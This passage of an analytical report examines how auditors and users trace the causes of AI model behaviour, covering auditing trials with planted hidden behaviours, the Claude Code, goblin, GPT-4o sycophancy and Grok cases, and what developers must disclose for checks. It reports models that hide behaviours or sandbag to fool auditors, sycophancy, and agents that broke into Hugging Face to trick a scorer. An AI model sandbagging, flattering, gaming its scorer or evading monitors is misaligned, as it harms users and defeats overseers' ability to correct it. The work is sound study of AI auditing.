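Apart from Marks and colleagues' game, most of these trials tested whether auditors could find out what a model does, but the teacher already knows what the chatbot does and wants to know why. Auditors didn't have to name the training cause to earn any of the scores in the last seven rows. In AuditBench, for example, a model may have learned to flatter from conversations or from documents, and an auditor who answers "it flatters the user" gets full marks either way.

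One tool, which has the model write the user's side of a conversation, did reveal traces of training. When the agent used it on the model that favours Anthropic researchers, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training conversations. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the favouritism in 14 of 16 audits.

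The AuditBench models would allow a more relevant test. Researchers could tell auditors the behaviour and ask which of the four training methods had produced it. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. To test the teacher's problem, researchers could produce the same refusal through fine-tuning, a hidden system prompt or a filter, and ask auditors which one had caused it.

### From planted causes to commercial models

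A model with a planted behaviour is a useful test only if the training worked. *How to train your model organism* (2026) says that a valid test model should, among other things, reliably show the planted behaviour and remain about as capable as the original. According to that paper, Marks and colleagues reported how often their model showed the behaviour, but not whether it had kept its general abilities. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 smaller AuditBench models and accepted only the 7 that showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. An auditor who misses a behaviour that the model hardly ever shows hasn't necessarily failed. Sheshadri and colleagues' main results come from the larger Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour more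 often than the original model.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, whereas a problem that emerges during ordinary training may be spread more widely. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained some models almost entirely on material about the secret, and white-box tools found the secret word unrealistically well. They then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, but they still expect secrets that arise over several stages of training to be harder to find. If narrow training mainly helps white-box tools, the strong results for black-box tools are more notable, but both kinds of tool might do worse on a commercial model.

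These tests can also make detection look harder than it would be in practice. Taylor and colleagues' red team set out to fool the auditors, as a dishonest developer might. Taylor and colleagues argue that a model that accidentally learned to hold back might be easier to catch, since its written reasoning could reveal the plan. They also warn that ten test models and one blue team can't provide a reliable detection rate.

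Auditors in a trial usually know roughly what they are looking for, which can make a large difference. A fixed set of black-box techniques detected the narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted in models only once the auditors knew whom the models favoured. Taylor, Treutlein and their colleagues included harmless models, which at least stops auditors from assuming that every model has a hidden problem. Sheshadri and colleagues instead vary how the models are trained. They recommend testing tools on many kinds of model, since nobody knows which training method produces models most like future commercial ones.

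Varying the training doesn't help when a behaviour has several causes. Each AuditBench model has one planted behaviour, and one correct guess earns full marks. Kimi K2.5's disclosures to investors fell to about 3% only when Aditya and Gerson removed several features of the scenario together, so an auditor who named just one would have been partly right. AuditBench's answer key is also incomplete, because the original Llama model had quirks that the researchers didn't remove. An agent that reports one of those gets no credit, even though it might be the more important finding in a real audit.

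## Deployed cases in which the developer later stated the cause

Outsiders normally have no known cause against which to check their explanations of a commercial model's behaviour, but sometimes the developer gives its own explanation after theirs are published. Comparing the two accounts gives a rough idea of how well outside explanations work on real products. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 can be compared by whether outsiders correctly described and dated the behaviour, found the component responsible (such as a default setting, a system prompt or a reward), and identified the specific change that caused it.

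### Claude Code: a user's report on 6,852 sessions

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, in which Claude reads and edits a user's files, sometimes for half an hour or more without supervision. In March 2026, many users complained that it had become careless and forgetful. According to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?*, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed one of the most detailed complaints on April 2 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. A copy of the complaint's analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 sessions from January 30 to April 1. Claude wrote the analysis from the user's logs.

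In the logs, Claude read files 6.6 times for every edit up to February 12, but only 2.0 times between March 8 and 23. Between the same two periods, the share of its edits made to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the user's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls.

The user suspected that Claude was reasoning less before it acted. This was hard to test because Claude Code stopped showing the reasoning in early March. However, each block of reasoning also has a signature, a string of characters that stays in the log when the text is gone. In 7,146 blocks where the log contained both, the length of the signature had a correlation of 0.971 with the length of the text, so the user could estimate the length of the hidden reasoning from the signatures. The median block shrank by 67%, from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February,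 and was about 600 after March 12.

The method works only if a signature's length measured the same thing throughout. Because customers normally see only a summary of Claude's reasoning, outsiders don't know whether the length reflects the summary or the reasoning behind it. If it reflects the summary, a change in how the summaries were written could look like a change in how much Claude reasoned. VentureBeat reports that Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said changes to the summaries had affected how some users measured Claude's thinking.

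The report's opening claim is that the decline in quality matches the hiding of the reasoning. Claude Code hid 1.5% of blocks on March 5, 58.4% on March 8 and all of them from March 12, and a separate complaint about quality also dates from March 8. Yet the user's own figures count against hiding as the cause. The estimated 67% fall came in February, when every block was still visible, and so did most of the fall in reads per edit:

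| Week beginning | File reads per edit | Changes to Claude Code that week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | Fault introduced on January 26 and removed on January 28 |
| February 2 | 6.3 | None named |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Model starts deciding for itself how long to reason |
| February 16 | 2.8 | None named |
| February 23 | 3.2 | None named |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Default effort lowered; hiding of reasoning begins |
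| March 9 | 2.2 | Hiding of reasoning complete |
| March 16 | 1.7 | None named |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Caching bug introduced |
| March 30 | 1.6 | None named |

The largest drop, from 21.8 to 6.3, came after Anthropic had removed the January fault and before any of the changes it later named to explain the complaints. The first row covers only three days, because the logs begin on January 30, so it may not be typical.

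The user's work changed over the same period. In February, the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In early March, the user moved to five to ten or more sessions at once across ten projects. Requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, although the user typed about the same number of prompts. The report attributes a five- to tenfold increase to this planned expansion and most of the rest to Claude's mistakes, but the logs don't show how much each contributed. An agent working on a less familiar project with less supervision might read less and make more mistakes even if the model hadn't changed.

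The expansion also means that the early baseline rests on far fewer edits. The 6.2% for the period to February 12 represents 72 edits, which implies a total of about 1,160, compared with nearly 15,000 between March 8 and 23.

Another of the report's measures is even weaker. A script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before. But the user wrote the script in response to such incidents and added each phrase after Claude had used it, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script didn't exist yet. Searching the older transcripts for the same phrases would have been a fair comparison. The user did this for self-corrections such as "oh wait", which rose from 8.2 to 21.0 per 1,000 tool calls.

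### Anthropic's changing account

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and, as bcherny, on the forum Hacker News. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not how long Claude reasoned. He named two other changes that could have affected how long it reasoned. On February 9, Anthropic had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, and on March 3 it had made medium effort the default for Claude Opus 4.6. Only the switch to adaptive thinking came early enough to explain the fall in February.

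Cherny later examined five transcripts from a different user, JamesSwift, using records that outsiders lack. Anthropic's telemetry (data that the tool sends back to the company) showed that JamesSwift had requested high effort every time, so the lower default couldn't explain the problem. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking was probably giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested turning it off. JamesSwift did so and soon reported similarly poor results, while another user reported a huge improvement. Neither compared the two settings on randomly chosen tasks, so their reports can't confirm or rule out Cherny's explanation.

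On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* named three causes:

| Cause | In force |
|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 |
| Caching bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 |
| System prompt line limiting the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 |

The caching bug caused the forgetfulness. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make the session faster and cheaper to resume. Instead, the program cleared all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working with less and less of that record.

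Adaptive thinking isn't among the three causes in Anthropic's final account, and the earliest of the three began in March. Anthropic has confirmed that quality fell in March and April, but its account doesn't explain the user's February figures. The cause of those figures may be the one Cherny gave earlier or the user's change of projects.

The user could hardly have found the other two causes. Anthropic added the prompt line two weeks after the data ended, and the caching bug was present for only the last seven days of the data. The user's interruptions almost doubled in those days, from 5.9 to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls, which may have been an effect of the bug. But Anthropic says that a change in how it displayed reasoning happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. It doesn't identify the change, and if it was the hiding of reasoning, the bug may never have affected this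 user.

Anthropic had the code, the telemetry and the prompts, and still needed more than a week to find and confirm the bug. Its staff and customers used different builds of the program, and an internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce. The source code and its history of changes, which outsiders lacked, proved important. Claude Opus 4.7 later found the bug when Anthropic gave it the relevant code, although Opus 4.6 did not.

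An outsider who knew what to vary could have tested all three causes. Users can set the effort level, and they can leave one session idle for over an hour while keeping another busy. Users in the Hacker News thread also found that they could edit Claude Code's system prompt, because the program runs on their own computers. Running the same tasks through the API, which the three changes did not affect, would have shown whether the fault lay in the tool or the model.

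The effect of the prompt line would have been hard to detect from outside. When Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, an outsider would need about 3,760 attempts with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Anthropic's first set of evaluations had not shown a drop. The drop could be due to chance, although its appearance in both models makes that less likely.

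### Better and worse guesses about Claude

Another user's analysis of Claude Code was more accurate. From nearly 120,000 API calls, seanGSISG concluded that the lifetime of Claude Code's prompt cache, which makes it cheaper to resend the same text, had dropped from an hour to five minutes in early March. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's Jarred Sumner replied that the company had deliberately made such a change on March 6, and disputed only that it was a change for the worse. seanGSISG had asked a narrower question than Laurenzo, and session logs are much better evidence about caching than about the quality of reasoning.

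A widely shared benchmark result was much less reliable. BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced on April 12 that Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first figure came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, accuracy had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that difference came from a single result that nobody had repeated.

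The report on the 6,852 sessions offers only weak support for many users' belief that Anthropic had cut Claude's reasoning to save computing power. If busy servers were the reason, reasoning should have been shortest during American working hours, but after March 8 it was about 18% shorter outside them. The report also treats low values at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time as signs of heavy load, but among 24 hourly values, a few will look low by chance.

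A week before the post-mortem, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that Anthropic denied any link to a shortage of computing power. Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026) reports that the company later acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but maintained that the problems had specific technical causes. Both statements could be true. Outsiders can tell from logs that reasoning became shorter, but they can't infer the motive, because a company would change the same setting whether it wanted faster replies or lower costs. Cherny gave both speed and more efficient use of tokens as reasons for the lower default.

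### OpenAI's goblins

In the same spring, OpenAI had to explain why its models kept mentioning goblins. Users had started a Hacker News thread called *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*. One of them suspected that the later stages of training were the cause. Another suggested that engineers already talk about gremlins in machines, and that such metaphors might help a model compress a complicated idea into one word. A third guess, quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, was that OpenAI had trained the model heavily on programming problems, which engineers like to call "cursed".

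By April 28, outsiders could also study the system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Willison (2026) quoted an instruction in it for GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. This was good evidence that OpenAI knew about the habit and was trying to suppress it, but it was no evidence of what caused it.

The website LM Arena, where people compare models, found the habit of mentioning goblins in its own traffic, but an hour of simple API prompts did not reproduce it, according to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. Those tests used either no system prompt or the Codex system prompt, which forbids mentioning goblins. The habit may also have been too rare for such a small test to detect. If a model mentions goblins in one reply in 1,000, 100 replies will include no mention of them about 90% of the time.

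OpenAI gave its explanation the next day, in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Its investigators had first counted words in ChatGPT's replies after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common and "gremlin" 52% more common. After GPT-5.4 they divided the replies by personality, a setting that lets users choose ChatGPT's style. The "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of the replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions per reply were therefore

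(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

times as frequent with Nerdy as without it.

That pattern could have come from the Nerdy system prompt rather than from training, because the prompt asked for playful language, which might include goblins. So the investigators compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned these creatures.

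Goblin mentions also increased in conversations without the Nerdy prompt, even though the developers had applied the reward only with it. The investigators tracked both kinds of reply through training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if mentions tripled from 1% to 3% of replies with the prompt, they might rise from 0.01% to about 0.03% without it. The model seemed to have learned a general habit from a reward meant for one style. OpenAI thinks later fine-tuning may have reinforced the habit, because developers sometimes fine-tune models on text that earlier models wrote. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins.

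An outsider could have repeated some of these steps, provided that they knew which setting to change:

| OpenAI's finding | What OpenAI used | What an outsider could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Goblins became more common with GPT-5.1 | Counts from ChatGPT traffic | Send the same prompts to the old and new versions while both were available |
| Nerdy replies mentioned them far more often | Traffic divided by personality | Ask the same questions with and without the Nerdy setting |
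| Nerdy supplied 66.7% of mentions | Traffic from all users | Nothing; this requires knowing how often people chose each setting |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creatures | Training outputs and their reward scores | Nothing |
| Mentions rose together with and without the Nerdy prompt | Samples taken during training | Compare released versions, which may differ in many other ways |
| Creature words were in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | The training examples | Nothing |
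| GPT-5.5 still liked goblins, without the Nerdy setting | Employees' tests and traffic | Prompt GPT-5.5 directly, or remove the goblin instruction from Codex |

The second step would have taken few queries. If ordinary replies mention goblins one time in 1,000 and Nerdy replies 78 times as often, 100 Nerdy replies would almost certainly contain at least one mention. In a randomised test, this would have established the Nerdy setting as an input cause. The last step was also possible, because OpenAI published a command for running Codex without the instruction. An outsider who still found goblins in GPT-5.5 could have ruled out the Nerdy prompt as their immediate cause and would have had some reason to suspect training. But no information available outside the company could have identified the particular reward responsible.

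OpenAI's evidence for that reward is strong but incomplete. Outputs that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favoured their style rather than the word. Rewriting the outputs without the creatures and scoring them again would help separate these explanations. Goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's replies after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, but this decline is a test of the prompt, not the reward. If Nerdy users then received ordinary replies, total mentions should have fallen by about 66% even without any effect from the reward.

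Retraining the model without the reward would be a more direct test. OpenAI has since removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data. It hasn't reported the effect of either step alone, so if a future model stopped mentioning goblins, we couldn't tell which step was responsible. OpenAI itself writes that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. This is a well-supported level 4 on the confidence scale, because nobody has reported the retraining experiment and no independent party has checked the records.

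### Flattery in GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had a more serious problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Soon after OpenAI finished releasing an update on April 25, 2025, users complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

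Users correctly identified the behaviour and when it began within days, even though OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance. They could reasonably attribute the behaviour to the update, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed the model, its system prompt or both. The fact that a new system prompt reduced the flattery wouldn't have settled this either, because an instruction can counteract behaviour that came from training.

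In its brief first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer account that OpenAI published on May 2, comparing it to a good report on a service outage. According to that account, the update combined several changes, including better use of customer feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

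A small example shows how that could happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the new reward has weight w and the main one 1 − w, the totals are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w.

The honest reply scores higher overall as long as w is below one-third. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though the main reward hasn't changed and is still higher for the honest reply.

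This explanation remains uncertain. OpenAI called its account an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. If the flattery came from their combination, establishing the cause would require retraining the model with different combinations of the changes. Three changes, each present or absent, give eight versions. OpenAI doesn't report doing this. Restoring the earlier model shows that something in the update was responsible, but doesn't identify which part.

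Some retellings have dropped this caution. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI attributed the flattery to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which makes one suspected contributor sound like the established cause. Others kept it, such as *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its 'sychophant-y' ChatGPT update*, which reports that the changes "could have partly led" to the problem.

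After the disclosure, outsiders added useful judgement but no independent evidence. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* records that Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, found it interesting that OpenAI was using the thumbs data as an additional reward for the first time, and thought it risky to include at all. Before May 2, an outsider could have guessed that a reward for pleasing users had caused the flattery, but new fine-tuning examples with a warmer tone could also have caused it.

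### Grok's unauthorised instruction

The case of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is simpler. On May 14, 2025, its account on the social network X began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. Many users suspected a hidden instruction, and some of Grok's replies mentioned having received one. The next day, xAI said that an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt had directed it to give a particular response on a political topic.

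The users had good reason to suspect the system prompt before xAI confirmed that it was the cause. The same subject appeared in answers to very different questions, so the wording of any one question was unlikely to be the cause. The behaviour also began suddenly and stopped within a day, and a developer can change a prompt much faster than it can retrain and release a model. Grok's statements about its instructions were weaker evidence, since a chatbot's explanation can be made up.

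xAI didn't publicly name the person responsible or give a motive. It did start publishing Grok's system prompts, which helps outsiders study later behaviour. A current prompt can't show what the instruction said on May 14.

### How the outside explanations scored

The scores below are based on the assumption that each developer's final account is correct. The Claude Code scores are for the report on the 6,852 sessions, and the scores in the other cases are for explanations that users offered before the developer gave its own.

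| Case | Behaviour | Timing | Component | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Right: quality had fallen | Partly right: Anthropic's account covers March but not February | Partly right: less reasoning, but not the effort setting | Mostly wrong: hiding the reasoning changed only the display |
| Goblins | Right | Partly right: many noticed with GPT-5.4, although OpenAI traced a rise to GPT-5.1 | Partly right: some suspected training | Wrong: the guesses did not include the Nerdy reward |
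| GPT-4o | Right | Right | Partly right: the update, but not which part of it | Not identified before OpenAI's account |
| Grok | Right | Right | Right: the system prompt | Partly right: an instruction, but not who added it or why |

Outsiders were better at describing the behaviour than at identifying its cause, except in the Grok case, where a single instruction had an obvious effect. In the other three cases, the developer had made several changes close together or had changed the model's training, and outsiders could see only the combined result.

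The perfect score for behaviour partly reflects which cases developers choose to explain. A developer is unlikely to publish an explanation unless many people have noticed a problem and the company agrees that it exists. If users complain about a decline that never happened, the company may deny it or ignore them, and the complaint isn't scored. BridgeMind's benchmark claim would have counted as a poor outside inference, but Anthropic didn't discuss it in its post-mortem. Subtle failures are also missing, because if a model gives slightly worse medical advice in one language, too few people may notice for anyone to investigate.

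Four cases would be too few even without this selection. A method that works only 47% of the time would still succeed in all four about one time in twenty.

Judging outsiders' explanations after the developer has announced the cause can also make outsiders seem more accurate than they were. When thousands of people discuss a fault, somebody will probably suspect the right component, and it's easy to remember that guess and forget the others. A fair test would record each explanation and its author's confidence before the developer's announcement, along with the product the reports concern. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes a discussion in which users reported odd habits in Grok, and some participants noted that one Grok bot runs on an undisclosed model that can change over time. Such reports may describe a habit correctly without identifying which model has it.

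The developers' accounts, against which outside inferences are checked, may be incomplete or wrong. Anthropic's explanation changed over several weeks, and OpenAI expanded its account of GPT-4o within days. Companies also choose which records to reveal, and have an interest in presenting a fault as a mistake they have already fixed. Outside checks have been rare and mostly informal. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one Reddit user reported that Claude Code's system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had removed them. The same user wrote a script to counteract five faults, and InfoQ took the resulting improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. Because the script addressed all five at once, the improvement can't show that the length limit was responsible. Customers can read Claude Code's prompt,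 but checking OpenAI's claim about the Nerdy reward would require access to its training records.

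## What developers must disclose, and how it can be checked

How much a developer has to disclose depends on the causal claim. To test whether a hidden instruction causes the worm refusals, the teacher needs the text of the instruction and a way to run the model without it, but not the weights or the training data. The table gives the least disclosure that could settle each kind of claim (level 5 on the scale of confidence). A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saved partway through training.

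| Claim | Least disclosure | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| A change on a known date caused the behaviour | A log of every change to the model, prompts, filters and default settings, and access to the versions before and after | Undo each change separately and in combination |
| A hidden system prompt caused it | The full prompt, and a bare-model endpoint, which runs the same model without the rest of the service | Ask the same questions with and without the prompt |
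| A filter or router caused it | Records of which components handled each request, and a way to switch them off | Repeat the requests with each component off |
| A computation inside the network caused it | Weights and activations, or a service that runs the auditor's experiments on them | Alter the computation and see whether the behaviour stops |
| Certain training data caused it | A search of the data, the last checkpoint before the model saw them, and retraining | Retrain without the data |
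| A reward caused it | Reward scores, checkpoints and retraining | Retrain without the reward |
| The developer intended it | Design documents, instructions to the people who rated replies, and staff messages | Read them, since no experiment on the model can show intent |

### From the claim to the experiment

Suppose the refusal rate jumps on September 3, and the developer's log shows that a new version of the model, a shorter system prompt and a stricter filter all went live that day. The log rules out later changes as causes, but someone still has to undo the three changes separately to find the effect of each. The log is more useful if it also records which accounts received each change and when, because companies often release a change to a small share of accounts first. If the developer picked those accounts at random, the auditor can treat the release as an experiment and compare them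 with the other accounts on the same day.

A bare-model endpoint lets evaluators measure the model's behaviour separately from the effects of the system prompt and filter. Suppose the chatbot refuses 62% of worm questions on the public service, 60% with the filter off, 21% without the system prompt and 19% with neither. The prompt then adds 41 percentage points whether the filter is on or off, the filter adds 2, and the remaining 19 come from the model itself. Some outside evaluators already get roughly this kind of access. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June with API access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning (METR, 2026). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text.

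An auditor who doesn't have a model's weights can still test an internal cause if the developer runs the experiment on request. Suppose the developer's engineers find a pattern of activations that occurs almost only before refusals. The auditor supplies new questions and asks the engineers to remove the pattern while the model answers. If the refusal rate falls from 62% to 5%, and removing random patterns of the same size leaves it at about 60%, the pattern is an internal cause of refusals. The random patterns are needed as a control because any large disturbance might stop the model from refusing by making it write nonsense.

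Identifying causes in training takes the most disclosure, so it makes sense to start with the records that are easiest to produce. A search of the training data can show whether it included the security company's page or anything like it. Refusal rates at successive checkpoints show when the behaviour appeared. If the rate was 5% before reinforcement learning and 61% afterwards, the developer can take pairs of replies to the same worm question, one a refusal and one an answer, and check which gets the higher reward. OpenAI's explanation of the goblins relies on evidence of this kind.

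To establish the cause, the developer has to retrain the model, but it can start from the last checkpoint before reinforcement learning, which takes much less compute than starting from scratch. The number of runs needed depends on how much chance affects training. If the refusal rate typically varies by 10 points between otherwise identical runs, two runs with the reward and two without would be enough to detect a fall from 62% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point fall, the developer would need about 16 runs with the reward and 16 without.

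### The argument for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need both white-box access and "outside-the-box" access to the developer's code, data, documents and internal test results. It also describes a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights.

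They object to black-box audits partly because queries alone can't show whether the model or the filters caused a behaviour, or prove that no failure exists. White-box access lets the auditor calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output, which makes the search for failures more efficient. Fine-tuning the model can reveal harmful abilities that earlier training had hidden but not removed.

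For explaining behaviour, the argument for outside-the-box access is the stronger one, because a training cause would appear in the training records. If a developer used ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, an auditor who knows this can look for the biases that group is likely to have. Casper and colleagues also cite researchers who searched widely used public datasets and found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked, without having to infer its presence from a model's outputs.

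One of their white-box examples is less convincing. In it, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't pander. But few models would pass this test, because if a user writes "I'm a conservative", the representations will almost certainly contain some trace of the statement. Finding the trace wouldn't show that it affects the answers, so the auditor would still have to remove it and see whether the answers change.

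In the tests with planted causes, white-box tools also helped less with finding unknown behaviours than this argument implies. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for developers and so has an interest in wider access.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers object that auditors could leak trade secrets or a dangerous model. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. A research API could run the auditor's analyses on the developer's computers and return only the results. The auditor could also develop a test on a mock model and mock data, then have the developer run it on the real ones.

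Deciding which results are safe to return is difficult. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights would do little harm, but that sharing the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the weights. For example, in the output layer described earlier, z = Wh, an auditor who knows both h and z for d independent activations can solve for the whole matrix W. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which a developer can object to a request and someone else can rule on it.

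Auditors who need unrestricted access could work at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, to nuclear facilities. Financial auditors work under confidentiality clauses, common standards and laws against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own staff may be a greater risk than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to recruit staff. They concede that, without supporting laws, companies may have less control over auditors than over employees.

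The security objection has some force. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The stolen key was for public models, and someone who stole credentials from an evaluator of unreleased models could do more damage.

Companies also have less respectable reasons to refuse, since an audit may reveal poor performance or careless risk management and expose them to lawsuits. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as checking its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google may often be right about measuring what a system does, but testing inputs and outputs cannot replace the records of how a company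 trained a model.

### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented case of outside access so far followed a cyberattack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they learned at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

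OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days and then twice more, for six days in total between July 29 and August 16. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits, mostly because the transcripts were too long for people to read. AI agents did much of the reading and made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.

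About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the required way. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these impossible tasks, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that impossible tasks cause agents to look for ways to cheat.

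That explanation is plausible, but the investigators had no good comparison group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the transcripts covered only those that had used the board. It would have helped to know what share of all the agents had impossible tasks. If the share was 35% overall and 80% among agents on the board, agents with impossible tasks were about seven times as likely to use the board as agents with solvable ones. An experiment would have been better, but the investigators could not run the main model on solvable tasks because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

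The investigation also did not establish how the behaviour arose in training, which was not among the seven questions OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests, but the investigators had agreed not to pursue this. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. It also limited the public report to 30 verbatim extracts of reasoning, while the private version contained more than 100. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

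### The agreements of November 2026

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the attack to argue that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught behaviour that arose much earlier in development. By then, according to the blogger thezvi, Anthropic had pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to do the same.

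This autumn, METR published reviews of the misalignment and automated research sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Such reviews check a developer's claims about risk, and a company could pass one without anyone having explained why a model behaves in a particular way.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors:

| Assessor | Task | Access | Limits |
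|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to subvert their controls, and whether tests, internal use or monitoring would reveal it | Six people for four months; code, data, rewards and checkpoints | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff only |
| METR | Behaviour against the developer's intentions in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, outputs from training and tests, monitoring records | One training run in the first phase |
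| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying the model's internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Only Apollo's task directly concerns a training cause. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will investigate whether training gives models an incentive to subvert "their own or their successors'" controls. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the team will receive reinforcement learning results, along with the rewards and any available reasoning. If outputs that hid an error from a monitor received higher rewards than honest outputs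 for the same task, that would be evidence of such an incentive.

However, stored results can only show the rewards for things that a model tried. A reward might favour sabotage that no model attempted during training. To find that out, Apollo would have to write examples of sabotage and have OpenAI's reward system score them. Showing that the incentive had changed a model's behaviour would also require retraining the model without the reward, which OpenAI's list of what it will provide to Apollo doesn't mention.

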